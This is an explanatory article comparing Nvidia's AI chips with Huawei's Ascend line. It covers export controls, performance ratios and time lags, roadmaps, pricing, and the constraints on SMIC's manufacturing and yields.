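# How long Nvidia's lead over Chinese AI chipmakers can last

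## The claim that Nvidia's lead will last, and the terms it uses

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips. An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Since October 2022 the United States has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China. Chinese companies also design AI chips. The leading one is Huawei, which is best known for telecommunications equipment and calls its AI chips Ascend.

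Many analysts think Chinese AI chips are several years behind Nvidia's and will remain so. The research organisation Epoch AI expects a lag of three to four years until at least 2030. The question matters for US policy. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that the decision came partly from concern that Huawei was becoming a viable competitor. He thinks this concern was mistaken, and that much of the case for the sale was therefore mistaken too.

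### The argument and how to test it

The case for a lasting lead has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Chinese AI chips are years behind. Huawei's best chip performs at a level that Nvidia reached several years ago.
2. Export controls restrict the inputs that China needs to catch up, chiefly the machines that print the finest circuits and the fastest kind of memory.
3. Nvidia keeps moving, with a faster chip roughly every year.
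4. So the gap persists.

How far Chinese chips lag behind Nvidia's depends on the measure. By Epoch AI's figures, Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022 but reads its memory at a comparable speed. That probably explains why industry analysts in the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall*, from June 2026, call the Ascend 950 roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. The H200 is close to an H100 with faster memory, so the comparison doesn't hold for raw arithmetic.

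The controls have leaked, which complicates the second premise. McGuire writes that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms also stockpiled more than ten million units of foreign memory before the memory controls took effect, and expects that stock to run out in 2026. Huawei's past output is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese factories can do alone, and what they make once the stocks are gone will be a better test.

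How long Nvidia's lead lasts depends on its progress relative to Huawei's. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2026 that its newest generation, Rubin, earned nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments (NDTV Profit, *'Momentum Is Real'*). But Epoch AI cites reports that the denser Rubin Ultra racks have been delayed to 2028, and Huawei brought its schedule forward in September 2026. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of Epoch AI's work, Somala and Bye (2026) put Huawei's target at a sevenfold gain over two chip generations, but still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030.

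The claim that Nvidia's lead will last can refer to either a performance ratio or a time lag. The performance ratio is the leader's performance divided by the follower's on the same date. The time lag is how many years after the leader the follower reaches the same performance level. If the follower stays four years behind while the leader's progress speeds up, the lag is constant but the ratio grows. Epoch AI forecasts a steady lag and a ratio that rises, on paper, from about 7 in 2026 to about 17.5 in 2027.

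Epoch AI's forecast runs to 2030 largely because Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced chip-printing machines before then. If China does produce them, the argument's second premise weakens, whatever Nvidia does.

### A lead per chip, in total output, and in sales

People who say that Nvidia leads, or has lost its lead, may be talking about any of three quantities.

A lead per chip compares the performance of one Nvidia chip with that of one Chinese chip. A lead in total computing power compares performance per chip multiplied by the number of chips made. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each about one-seventh as fast, giving it about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total computing power. A large new memory factory in China could increase the number of Ascend chips without making any of them faster, while a better design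 could make each chip faster without increasing the number made.

Nvidia has already lost its lead in sales inside China, measured by market share. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that the company had about 95% of the market before the export controls. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40% in 2025, and predicted that Nvidia would have about 8% and Huawei 50% in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. In November 2026 Nvidia said it would stop shipping the older data-centre chips it still had licences to sell there, according to Hindustan Times' *'We've got this'*.

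This loss is weak evidence about the quality of Huawei's chips, because Washington restricted what Nvidia could sell and Beijing steered buyers towards domestic suppliers. Sales can still affect the other two quantities over time, since revenue pays for the next design and a larger user base improves the software. Much of the dispute over export controls is about how strong that effect is.

### What an AI chip consists of

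The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that a customer buys. In comparisons between Nvidia and Huawei, it usually means the package. The difference affects production counts. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, contains two large dies, so a million good dies are enough for only half a million chips.

The logic die does the computing. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run and how well the rest of the chip supplies them with data. The process node, a generation of manufacturing technology named in nanometres, sets how densely a factory can pack transistors onto the die. Manufacturers cannot make a die much larger than 850 square millimetres, and large dies are more likely to contain a defect, which lowers the yield, the share of dies that work.

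High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies, sits beside the logic die. An interposer, usually a thin piece of silicon with dense copper wiring, lies beneath both and connects them through thousands of short paths. It also allows several logic dies to sit side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, joins two logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in this way. Outside the package, fast links connect a group of chips into a scale-up domain, in which they work nearly as one machine. Nvidia's standard domain has 72 chips, and the one Huawei introduced in 2025 has 384.

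AI chips can work with numbers in different formats, such as FP16, FP8 and FP4, which use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less precise but allow more operations per second, so an advertised speed means little without its format. Nvidia's H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. US export rules account for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies peak operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 in either format (989 × 16 or 1,979 × 8).

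Analysts often convert computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. H100-equivalents and TPP both describe theoretical peak performance and leave out memory, networking and software. TPP also doesn't reflect whether a chip can run short number formats. The Ascend 910C has no built-in support for FP8 or FP4, as McGuire points out, so comparing chips by TPP alone overstates its performance relative to chips that do.

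A buyer's needs also depend on the work. Training fits a model to data and occupies very large numbers of chips together for long periods, so it requires both fast arithmetic and fast memory. Inference runs the finished model for users in two stages. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the user's input in bulk, which requires mostly arithmetic. In the second, decode, it produces the answer piece by piece and rereads the model from memory for each piece, which requires mostly memory bandwidth. Huawei therefore sells the Ascend 950 in two versions, with the same logic dies but different memory.

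Programmers use all this hardware through a software platform, which translates their code into instructions for the chip, supplies tested routines for common operations and coordinates work across many chips. Nvidia's platform is CUDA and Huawei's is CANN. The platform largely determines utilisation, the share of peak performance that a real workload obtains. An earlier Epoch AI article, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, named software as one of China's two main bottlenecks, alongside manufacturing, and described the Chinese platforms as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable.

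### The companies and their suppliers

Nvidia and Huawei both rely on other companies to help make their chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC makes the logic dies. Huawei relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and increasingly on CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer.

| Input | Nvidia's source | Huawei's source |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC (China); earlier also TSMC |
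| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT and the smaller XMC (China); stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory |
| Machines that print the circuits | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) |
| Software platform | CUDA | CANN |

Much of the difference between the two columns comes from the lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. EUV light prints finer patterns than DUV. The Dutch company ASML makes the EUV machines that TSMC uses, with some American components and technology, and China is not allowed to buy them. SMIC can print nearly as finely with DUV only by printing a single layer in several passes, which slows production and raises its cost.

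Huawei also has domestic rivals. Cambricon specializes in designing AI chips, and the internet company Alibaba designs its own through its subsidiary T-Head. US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories, so these companies compete with Huawei for scarce domestic manufacturing capacity. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's high-bandwidth memory will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as its rivals grow. The designers vary widely in strength. McGuire rates Cambricon's best chip at 80% of the performance of the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

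### What the US controls were for

In October 2022, the United States banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. According to McGuire, the goal was to preserve the American advantage in AI by making it hard for China to develop or run models at scale, since both require enormous numbers of chips. Banning exports of finished chips achieves little if China can make equivalents, so controls on manufacturing matter as much. The United States began restricting chipmaking tools under the first Trump administration, expanded those restrictions under Biden, and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. It has since loosened its controls by approving H200 sales, then tightened them in November 2026 with a rule against renting Nvidia's advanced chips to Chinese companies.

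### Who holds which view

Epoch AI and McGuire both expect the lead to last and attribute much of it to export controls. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei may eventually catch up, but probably not by 2030. McGuire treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work, and argues that Washington should keep them.

Huang argues that the controls handed China's market to Huawei. According to the Polish outlet XYZ's *Jensen Huang*, he told CNBC around the time of Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 that Nvidia had in effect conceded that market, and that Huawei was thriving there because Nvidia had left. He resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, and Kress ran the company until Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. He still held his view of the controls on 1 December, when he told members of Congress that restrictions on American suppliers can give Huawei "a protected home market",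 in remarks the Business Times published as *‘I take full responsibility’*. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view. Even if Huang is right, Nvidia could have a large lead per chip, because his complaint is about sales and what Huawei may build with them.

Huawei's leaders concede that their chips are weaker but say that their systems can compete. *Huawei Connect 2025*, by the consultancy Forrester, reports that Eric Xu, then Huawei's rotating chairman, told the company's annual conference in September 2025 that export controls had forced it to build a domestic supply chain. *Huawei Touts '62 Times Quicker' AI Chips to Overwhelm Nvidia* (Ticong, 2025) describes the plan Huawei presented there, which uses fast links between thousands of Ascend chips to compensate for the weakness of each one. He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's semiconductor business, was more guarded when asked in 2026 how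 its technology compared with that of rivals. She said that Huawei had found "pretty good solutions" and that only time would tell who could move faster. Outsiders cannot yet judge how well Huawei's largest systems perform, because the company does not publish the necessary network measurements.

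## Turning a performance gap into years

Converting a performance ratio into a time lag requires knowing how quickly Nvidia's chips improved over the period in question.

If Nvidia has multiplied its performance by a growth factor *g* in each year of the lag, the ratio today is *g* raised to the power of the lag:

ratio = *g*^lag

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the lag:

lag = ln(ratio) / ln(*g*)

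A fourfold performance gap means a lag of two years if Nvidia doubles its performance every year, but about four years if Nvidia improves by only 40% a year.

The formula explains how Epoch AI can forecast a rising ratio with a steady lag of four years. The ratio for 2026 is 6.75, which implies that Nvidia improved by about 1.6 times a year. The ratio for 2027 is about 17.5, which implies about 2.05 times a year. The ratio more than doubles because the four years up to 2027 include a bigger jump by Nvidia than the four years up to 2026.

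The growth factor has to be Nvidia's own, measured over the years of the lag. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, shows why. In 2024 Huawei's Ascend 910C had a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second (TB/s) and Nvidia's B200 had 8, a ratio of 2.5. Nvidia's H100 had reached 3.3 TB/s in 2022, so Huawei was about two years behind. Between the H100 and the B200, Nvidia's bandwidth grew by a factor of about 1.56 a year, so the formula gives 2.1 years. These figures come from Epoch AI's article of July 2025, which also estimates that bandwidth grew by only 13% a year across all non-Chinese chips. Using that rate, the formula gives seven and a half years, far longer than the actual lag of about two.

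### TPP and H100-equivalents for one chip

The Ascend 950 has a peak speed of 1,000 trillion operations per second in FP8 and 2,000 trillion in FP4. Its TPP is 8,000 in either format (1,000 × 8 or 2,000 × 4). Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 trillion, so one Ascend 950 counts as about 0.51 of an H100.

The older Ascend 910C scores higher. It lacks FP8, so Epoch AI compares FP16 speeds. The 910C performs 752 trillion operations per second and the H100 performs 989 trillion, which makes the 910C equal to 0.76 of an H100. The 910C's TPP is about 12,000. By both measures, Huawei's 2026 chip is a third weaker than its 2025 chip. McGuire thinks this could mean that SMIC is struggling to make advanced AI chips at scale, and that TSMC made most or even all of the earlier ones.

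Customers may still find the 950 faster than the 910C. The 910C has to run 8-bit floating-point work at its FP16 speed, so the 950 is about a third faster at that work and about 2.7 times as fast at 4-bit work. TPP doesn't reflect this gain because it ignores whether a chip supports short formats.

A chip's TPP also varies with the number format used to calculate it if the chip favours short formats. Nvidia's Rubin performs 4,000 trillion operations per second in FP16, for a TPP of 64,000, and 17,500 trillion in FP8, for a TPP of 140,000. From the B200 to Rubin, Nvidia less than doubled FP16 speed but nearly quadrupled FP8 speed.

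Nvidia lists Rubin's FP4 speed as 50,000 trillion operations per second for inference and 35,000 trillion for training. The inference figure is "sparse", meaning the speed when the chip can skip some multiplications by zero, while the training figure is "dense", meaning the speed without skipping. Using the sparse figure would raise Rubin's advantage over the Ascend 950 from 17.5 times to 25 times.

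### Current chips and roadmaps

Huawei's roadmap dates from September 2025. In his speech to the company's annual conference, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) promised a new generation of Ascend chips every year, each with twice the computing power of the last. At the same conference a year later, Huawei moved the Ascend 960DT, the version with faster memory, from the fourth quarter of 2027 to the first, according to Infobae's *Huawei adelanta tres trimestres el lanzamiento de su chip Ascend 960DT* (2026). It also moved the 960PR one quarter earlier, kept the 970 in 2028 and added a 980 for 2029.

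The speeds below are dense peaks in quadrillions (thousands of trillions) of operations per second. A dash means the chip lacks the format or Huawei's roadmap has no figure for it.

| Chip | Available | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 0.99 | 1.98 | – | 4.8 | 1.0 |
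| Nvidia B200 | Late 2024 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 9 | 8 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 2.5 | 5 | 13.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 4 | 17.5 | 35 | 19.2 | 8.8 |
| Ascend 910C | 2024 | 0.75 | – | – | 3.2 | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950PR | Q1 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | Q4 2026 | – | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.51 |
| Ascend 960 (planned) | DT: Q1 2027; PR: Q3 2027 (both originally Q4 2027) | – | 2 | 4 | 8 to 9.6 (DT) | 1.0 |
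| Ascend 970 (planned) | 2028 | – | 4 | 8 | 14.4 | 2.0 |

A few entries are calculated from other figures. The FP8 speeds of the B200 and B300 are twice their FP16 speeds, and the B200's FP4 speed is twice its FP8 speed. Xu promised that the Ascend 960 would have twice the 950's memory bandwidth, which would make it 8 TB/s. But he also said that the 970 would have at least 1.5 times the bandwidth of the 960, and Epoch AI gives 14.4 TB/s for the 970, so the 960 could have as much as 9.6 TB/s.

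The table also shows that, in raw arithmetic, Huawei was roughly four to six years behind Nvidia when the Ascend 950 launched in early 2026. That chip's TPP of 8,000 lies between that of Nvidia's A100 from 2020 (about 5,000) and that of the H100 from 2022 (about 15,800). The Ascend 960 should match the H100 between four and five years after the H100's launch, compared with about five years on the original schedule. The Ascend 970 should come close to the B200 about four years after it. On arithmetic alone, the lower end of Epoch AI's range of three to four years looks generous to Huawei.

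The lag will shrink only if Huawei improves faster than Nvidia did at the same performance levels. Between the H100 and the B200, Nvidia's FP8 speed grew by about 1.5 times a year. If Huawei doubles its speed every year, it will cover that range faster than Nvidia did, and the lag will shorten. But between the B200 and Rubin, Nvidia's FP8 speed nearly doubled every year, so doubling at the same pace would only keep the lag constant. If Huawei continued to double after the 970, its 2030 chip would reach 16 quadrillion FP8 operations per second, slightly less than Rubin reached in 2026. Huawei's stated pace therefore implies a lag of about four years in 2030.

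### Why estimates range from three times to seventeen

In July 2025, Epoch AI found that Western chips were three times faster than Chinese ones, down from about ten times in 2018. A year later, it put the ratio at 6.75. The earlier estimate compares the B200 with the Ascend 910C in FP16, while the later one compares the B300 with the Ascend 950 in FP4.

In FP16 the B300 is still only 3.3 times as fast as the 910C. Moving from FP16 to FP4 makes the B300 5.4 times as fast. Huawei gained much less from the move, with the 950's FP4 speed only 2.7 times the 910C's FP16 speed. The apparent reversal between 2025 and 2026 results mostly from Nvidia's investment in low-precision formats and Huawei's switch to a smaller chip. Which estimate is more relevant depends on whether Chinese developers can use 4-bit arithmetic for their work. Training usually needs more precision than inference, so the FP4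 ratio probably overstates Nvidia's advantage there.

McGuire compared the companies' best chips by TPP in December 2025 and found that Nvidia's were about five times as powerful. He expected the ratio to reach seventeen by the second half of 2027. This is very close to Epoch AI's 17.5, but the two forecasts may not be comparing the same chips. Epoch AI's number equals Rubin's FP4 speed divided by the Ascend 950's (35 ÷ 2). At least two other pairs also give about seventeen:

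- Rubin's sparse FP4 figure gives a TPP of 200,000, which is 16.6 times that of the Ascend 910C.
- Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, was to deliver 5,000 quadrillion operations per second in FP8 per system, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia showcases Vera Rubin AI superchip*. Spread over 144 chips, that is about 35 quadrillion each, or 17.4 times the Ascend 960.

The similarity between the two forecasts is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

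Huawei's new schedule also changes the forecast for 2027. The ratio of 17.5 applies only while the Ascend 950 is Huawei's best chip. Once the 960DT is available, Rubin's advantage falls to 8.75 times (35 ÷ 4). If Huawei ships the 960DT in the first quarter as planned, the ratio for most of 2027 will be about half of what Epoch AI forecast, unless Nvidia releases a chip faster than Rubin that year.

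Executives have given much smaller estimates, without saying what they were measuring. Huang said in 2025 that China was "right behind us" and "very, very close", remarks that Epoch AI quoted and disputed. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the People's Daily in June 2025 that the company's single chips were a generation behind American ones. Nvidia's last three generations arrived in 2022, 2024 and 2026, so a generation on Nvidia's schedule is about two years.

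Ren's remark was reasonable for the 910C, the chip Huawei was selling at the time. It had three-quarters of the H100's peak speed in FP16, and the H100 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip. In practice the 910C was weaker than its peak speed suggests, mainly because of its software. The remark fits the Ascend 950 less well, because that chip has half the H100's speed in FP8 and the H100 is now two generations behind.

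### Memory bandwidth and price

Huawei is closer to Nvidia in memory bandwidth than in arithmetic. This matters most for the decode stage of inference. The table gives Nvidia's performance as a multiple of Huawei's.

| Measure | B300 against Ascend 950DT | Rubin against Ascend 950DT | Rubin against Ascend 960DT (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 speed | 5 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
| FP4 speed | 6.8 | 17.5 | 8.8 |
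| Memory bandwidth | 2 | 4.8 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

The lag in years is also shorter. The 950DT's bandwidth of 4 TB/s falls between that of the H100 (2022) and the H200 (2024), which puts Huawei two to four years behind in late 2026. If Huawei's suppliers can make faster memory than they do now, the 960DT should match the B200's bandwidth in early 2027, a little over two years after the B200's release. The lag in bandwidth per chip would then be about half the lag in arithmetic.

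Epoch AI's July 2025 article was even more optimistic about Chinese bandwidth. It reported growth of 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others, and suggested that Chinese chips could reach parity as soon as the next generation. But at those rates, closing the gap would take about ten years, since the B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of the 910C. The bandwidth of Nvidia's chips then grew much faster than 13% a year, and Rubin has 4.8 times the bandwidth of the 950DT.

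A lower price can offset weaker performance, since a buyer may be able to afford more chips. In 2022 Huawei's Ascend 910B had a little over a third of the H100's speed but cost about $16,000, compared with $44,000 for the H100. Epoch AI calculated that the two offered equal performance per dollar.

Epoch AI had no authoritative price for the 950DT, so it assumed about $20,000, compared with roughly $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the B300 delivers about 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar.

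Huawei has since raised the price. By September 2026 it was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, according to a Reuters report in Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) converts this to $37,255. The quote was 20% to 50% higher than two months earlier, mainly because high-bandwidth memory had become scarce and expensive. Bloomberg's sources put the increase at about 60% over three months, according to finanzen.net's *Huawei-Aktie*. A 60% increase would put the earlier price at about $23,000, close to what Epoch AI assumed.

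| Chip and price | FP4 operations per second per dollar (billions) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 at $40,000 | 338 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $20,000 (Epoch AI's assumption) | 100 | 0.20 |
| Ascend 950DT at $37,255 (September 2026) | 54 | 0.11 |
| Ascend 950PR at about $12,000 (September 2026) | 167 | 0.13 |

At the September price, the B300's advantage over the 950DT rises to about 6.3 times in arithmetic per dollar and 1.9 times in bandwidth per dollar. The B300 offers only about twice the arithmetic per dollar of the cheaper 950PR. The 950PR is Huawei's most competitive product on price for prefill, where its slower memory matters less.

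These ratios leave out electricity, networking and discounts on large orders. They are also of little use to customers in China, who cannot legally buy a B300 for $40,000. They are more useful in countries where both companies can sell.

### Dates and specifications that have already changed

A roadmap lists what a company intends to build. Its performance figures are peak speeds for chips that no outsider has tested, published by a company that wants customers to wait for its next product. It also omits how many chips the company will make. When Wang Tao, Huawei's current rotating chairman, announced the faster schedule in September 2026, he did not explain how Huawei would overcome its manufacturing bottlenecks, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Even if the first 960DT chips arrive on time, they could be scarce for months.

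McGuire wrote in December 2025 that Huawei would need two years to make a chip more powerful than the H200, because its roadmap then put the Ascend 960 in late 2027. If Huawei meets the new date, it will have taken about fifteen months.

Huawei has so far kept its speed target for the 960. It says a system of 4,096 of the chips will deliver 8,000 quadrillion operations per second in FP8, or about 1.95 quadrillion per chip, which matches the original target of 2 quadrillion. The 2025 roadmap described a larger system, with 15,488 chips. Infobae reports that Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, asked Huawei to clarify the discrepancy.

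The 950DT's release date is less clear. WinBuzzer's *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) reported in June that Huawei's cloud service expected to offer the chip from August, a quarter ahead of the roadmap. In September, Mint still gave Huawei's public date as the fourth quarter. Both dates may be right, because Huawei could offer the chip to its cloud customers before selling it widely.

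Nvidia's plans have changed too. Rubin arrived in the second half of 2026, as promised, and its first quarter of production shipments ended on 25 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. But its memory is slower than planned. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* listed a bandwidth of 22 TB/s, and Nvidia now lists 19.2 TB/s, about 13% less.

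Rubin Ultra has changed the most. TechSpot described a chip with four large logic dies, twice as many as Rubin. Epoch AI now assumes the chip will have the same amount of logic as Rubin and a slightly higher clock speed, which would give it 38 quadrillion FP4 operations per second against Rubin's 35. Epoch AI calls this assumption speculative and allows for anything up to twice Rubin's speed. Early reports gave the chip 1 terabyte of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is in short supply.

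These changes make the ratio for 2028 hard to predict. Epoch AI expected Rubin Ultra to be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960, which it treated as Huawei's 2028 chip. If the Ascend 970 arrives in 2028 and Nvidia's best chip is still a Rubin Ultra with 38 quadrillion operations per second, the ratio would be less than 5. Nvidia's following generation, Feynman, is also due in 2028 and would raise the ratio again.

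The time lag is less sensitive to launch dates than the ratio is. If the Ascend 960DT launched nine months earlier, the lag at the H100's level of performance would shrink by the same nine months, but the ratio would halve for as long as Rubin remained Nvidia's best chip. A forecast of the lag can therefore be wrong about a launch by several months and still be roughly right, but a forecast of the ratio in a given year depends heavily on which company launches first.

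## Why chips made in China are slower: transistor density, die size and yield

Huawei plans to make its AI chips four times as fast over two generations, from the Ascend 950 to the Ascend 970. Epoch AI expects SMIC to fit only about 20% more transistors into each square millimetre of silicon over the same period, so most of the gain has to come from something other than higher transistor density.

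A chip designer can put more computing into a package by packing transistors more densely, making each die larger or placing more dies side by side. These gains multiply, so doubling both the density and the silicon area gives four times as many transistors. If density rises by 20%, Huawei's Ascend 970 would need about 3.3 times as much silicon as the 950 to deliver four times the computing power, unless Huawei also improves the design or raises the clock speed. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 mm² each, so the 970 would need roughly 2,700 mm², about the area of four dies the size of those in the older 910C (665 mm² each).

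Transistor density and silicon area explain part of Nvidia's lead. Rubin has about twice the transistor density of the Ascend 950, and about twice the silicon area if its two logic dies are as large as Blackwell's, which are close to the maximum size. Together these account for a factor of about four in speed. Rubin's specified speed is 17.5 times the Ascend 950's, so the remaining factor of more than four comes from the design of the arithmetic units, the clock speed and the power the chip can draw. Some of that also depends on the manufacturing process, because transistors made on a better process run faster for the same power.

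Nvidia's packages are growing too. TSMC plans packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest possible die in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

### Printing fine lines without EUV

Transistor density depends on how closely a factory can place lines on silicon. DUV light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV, and a single DUV exposure cannot print lines much closer together than about 80 nanometres. SMIC's best process needs lines less than half that distance apart.

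Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. SMIC makes the chip on N+3, its most advanced node in mass production. The transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry current, are about 32 nanometres apart. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC produces them by self-aligned quadruple patterning:

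1. The lithography machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. The factory coats both sides of each line with a thin film and removes the original line. The two coatings remain, which doubles the number of lines and halves the spacing to 64 nanometres.
3. The factory repeats the process on the new lines, which brings the spacing to 32 nanometres.

Further exposures then cut the lines into separate pieces. SMIC appears to use the same technique for the finest layer of wiring. Every added mask and processing step costs money and creates another chance for a pattern to be misaligned with the one beneath it.

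SMIC's N+3 process fits 113.4 million transistors into a square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's older N6. But N6 needs only double patterning for its finest wiring, and Ahmad and Wagner judge N+3 to be more expensive and less mature. SMIC also takes longer to make chips. JP Morgan estimates that it needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware.

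TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), another teardown of the Kirin 9030, found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre nodes of TSMC and Samsung. N+3's finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, closer than the 36 nanometres in Intel's latest processors, but this is only one layer of many, so the figure can make the process look more advanced than it is. The Kirin 9030 is also inefficient. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does integer arithmetic 20% faster on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute the difference partly to Huawei's older core designs and partly to the process.

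SMIC can still increase transistor density without EUV. The table gives density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. The figures for N+4 and N+5 are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what is technically possible.

| Approximate date | SMIC node | SMIC density | TSMC node | TSMC density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | N+3 | 113 | N3P | 224 |
| 2028 | N+4 | 138 | A16 | More than 250 |
| By 2030 | N+5 | 164 | A14 | About twice SMIC's, by Epoch AI's forecast |

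To make N+4, SMIC would probably have to shrink the basic circuit cells and use quadruple patterning on at least one more wiring layer. For N+5, it would have to move the power wiring to the back of the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step plausible but expect the difficulties to accumulate. The N+4 they describe would only match the density of TSMC's N5, which Huawei was already using in 2020.

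### China's own lithography machines

SMIC's current DUV machines come mostly from ASML, and SMIC bought them before Dutch export controls took effect in 2023. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the American think tank CSIS, estimates that SMIC has enough of these machines to make 85,000 advanced wafers a month.

China has begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV, for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, July 2026). *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) identifies the manufacturer but dates the first viable domestic machine for 7-nanometre work to 2038. That date is hard to reconcile with production starting in 2026, unless the first machines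 are meant for older nodes.

The supply chain is not fully Chinese either. According to James, Chinese companies have less than 1% of the market for the light-sensitive coating that these machines need. In September the Financial Times reported that Huawei was funding Chinese lithography suppliers and pressing SMIC to use their tools. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the flagship machine contains lenses that Germany's Zeiss sells only to ASML.

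Domestic DUV machines would protect SMIC against tighter controls on equipment and servicing, but it would still need repeated patterning. China needs EUV to avoid that. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, confirmed in October 2026 that the country is developing EUV but gave no date, according to the Russian outlet iXBT's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026).

The Chinese startup Langdao Silex has displayed one component of an EUV machine, a prototype light source with an output of just over 15 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* compares this with ASML's early machines, which delivered up to 11 watts while exposing wafers in 2012. Langdao appears to measure power at the source, before losses in the mirrors, so the comparison makes its source look stronger than it is. A later ASML series started at 125 to 150 watts, still too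 little for mass production. Langdao expects to need another three to five years to commercialise its source, and a complete machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and positioning systems. This fits Epoch AI's expectation that domestic EUV machines will not arrive until after 2030.

### Yield and die size

Defects fall more or less at random on a silicon wafer. If a wafer has *D* defects per square centimetre and a die has an area of *A* square centimetres, the average die has *A* × *D* defects. The probability that it has none is:

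yield = exp(−*A* × *D*)

Epoch AI applies this to the Kirin 9020, a phone processor with an area of 137 mm² (1.37 cm²). If 70% of these dies work, the defect density is −ln(0.70) / 1.37, or about 0.26 per square centimetre. An 800 mm² (8 cm²) die made on the same process would have a yield of exp(−8 × 0.26), or about 12%.

The formula also shows why Huawei might have chosen smaller dies for the Ascend 950. The table below uses the same defect density for the 950 and the 910C. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's dies, and the 950's count is that number scaled by die area. Each chip needs two good dies.

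| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each logic die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 133 |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 47 |
| Chips per wafer, before packaging losses | 7 | 23 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer | 5 | 12 |

Each 950 has a third less computing power than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much as a wafer of 910Cs. Huawei would gain much less from small dies if SMIC's defect density were low. The switch to smaller dies therefore supports McGuire's suspicion that SMIC struggles to make large AI chips, although it was also a sensible way to use the wafers available.

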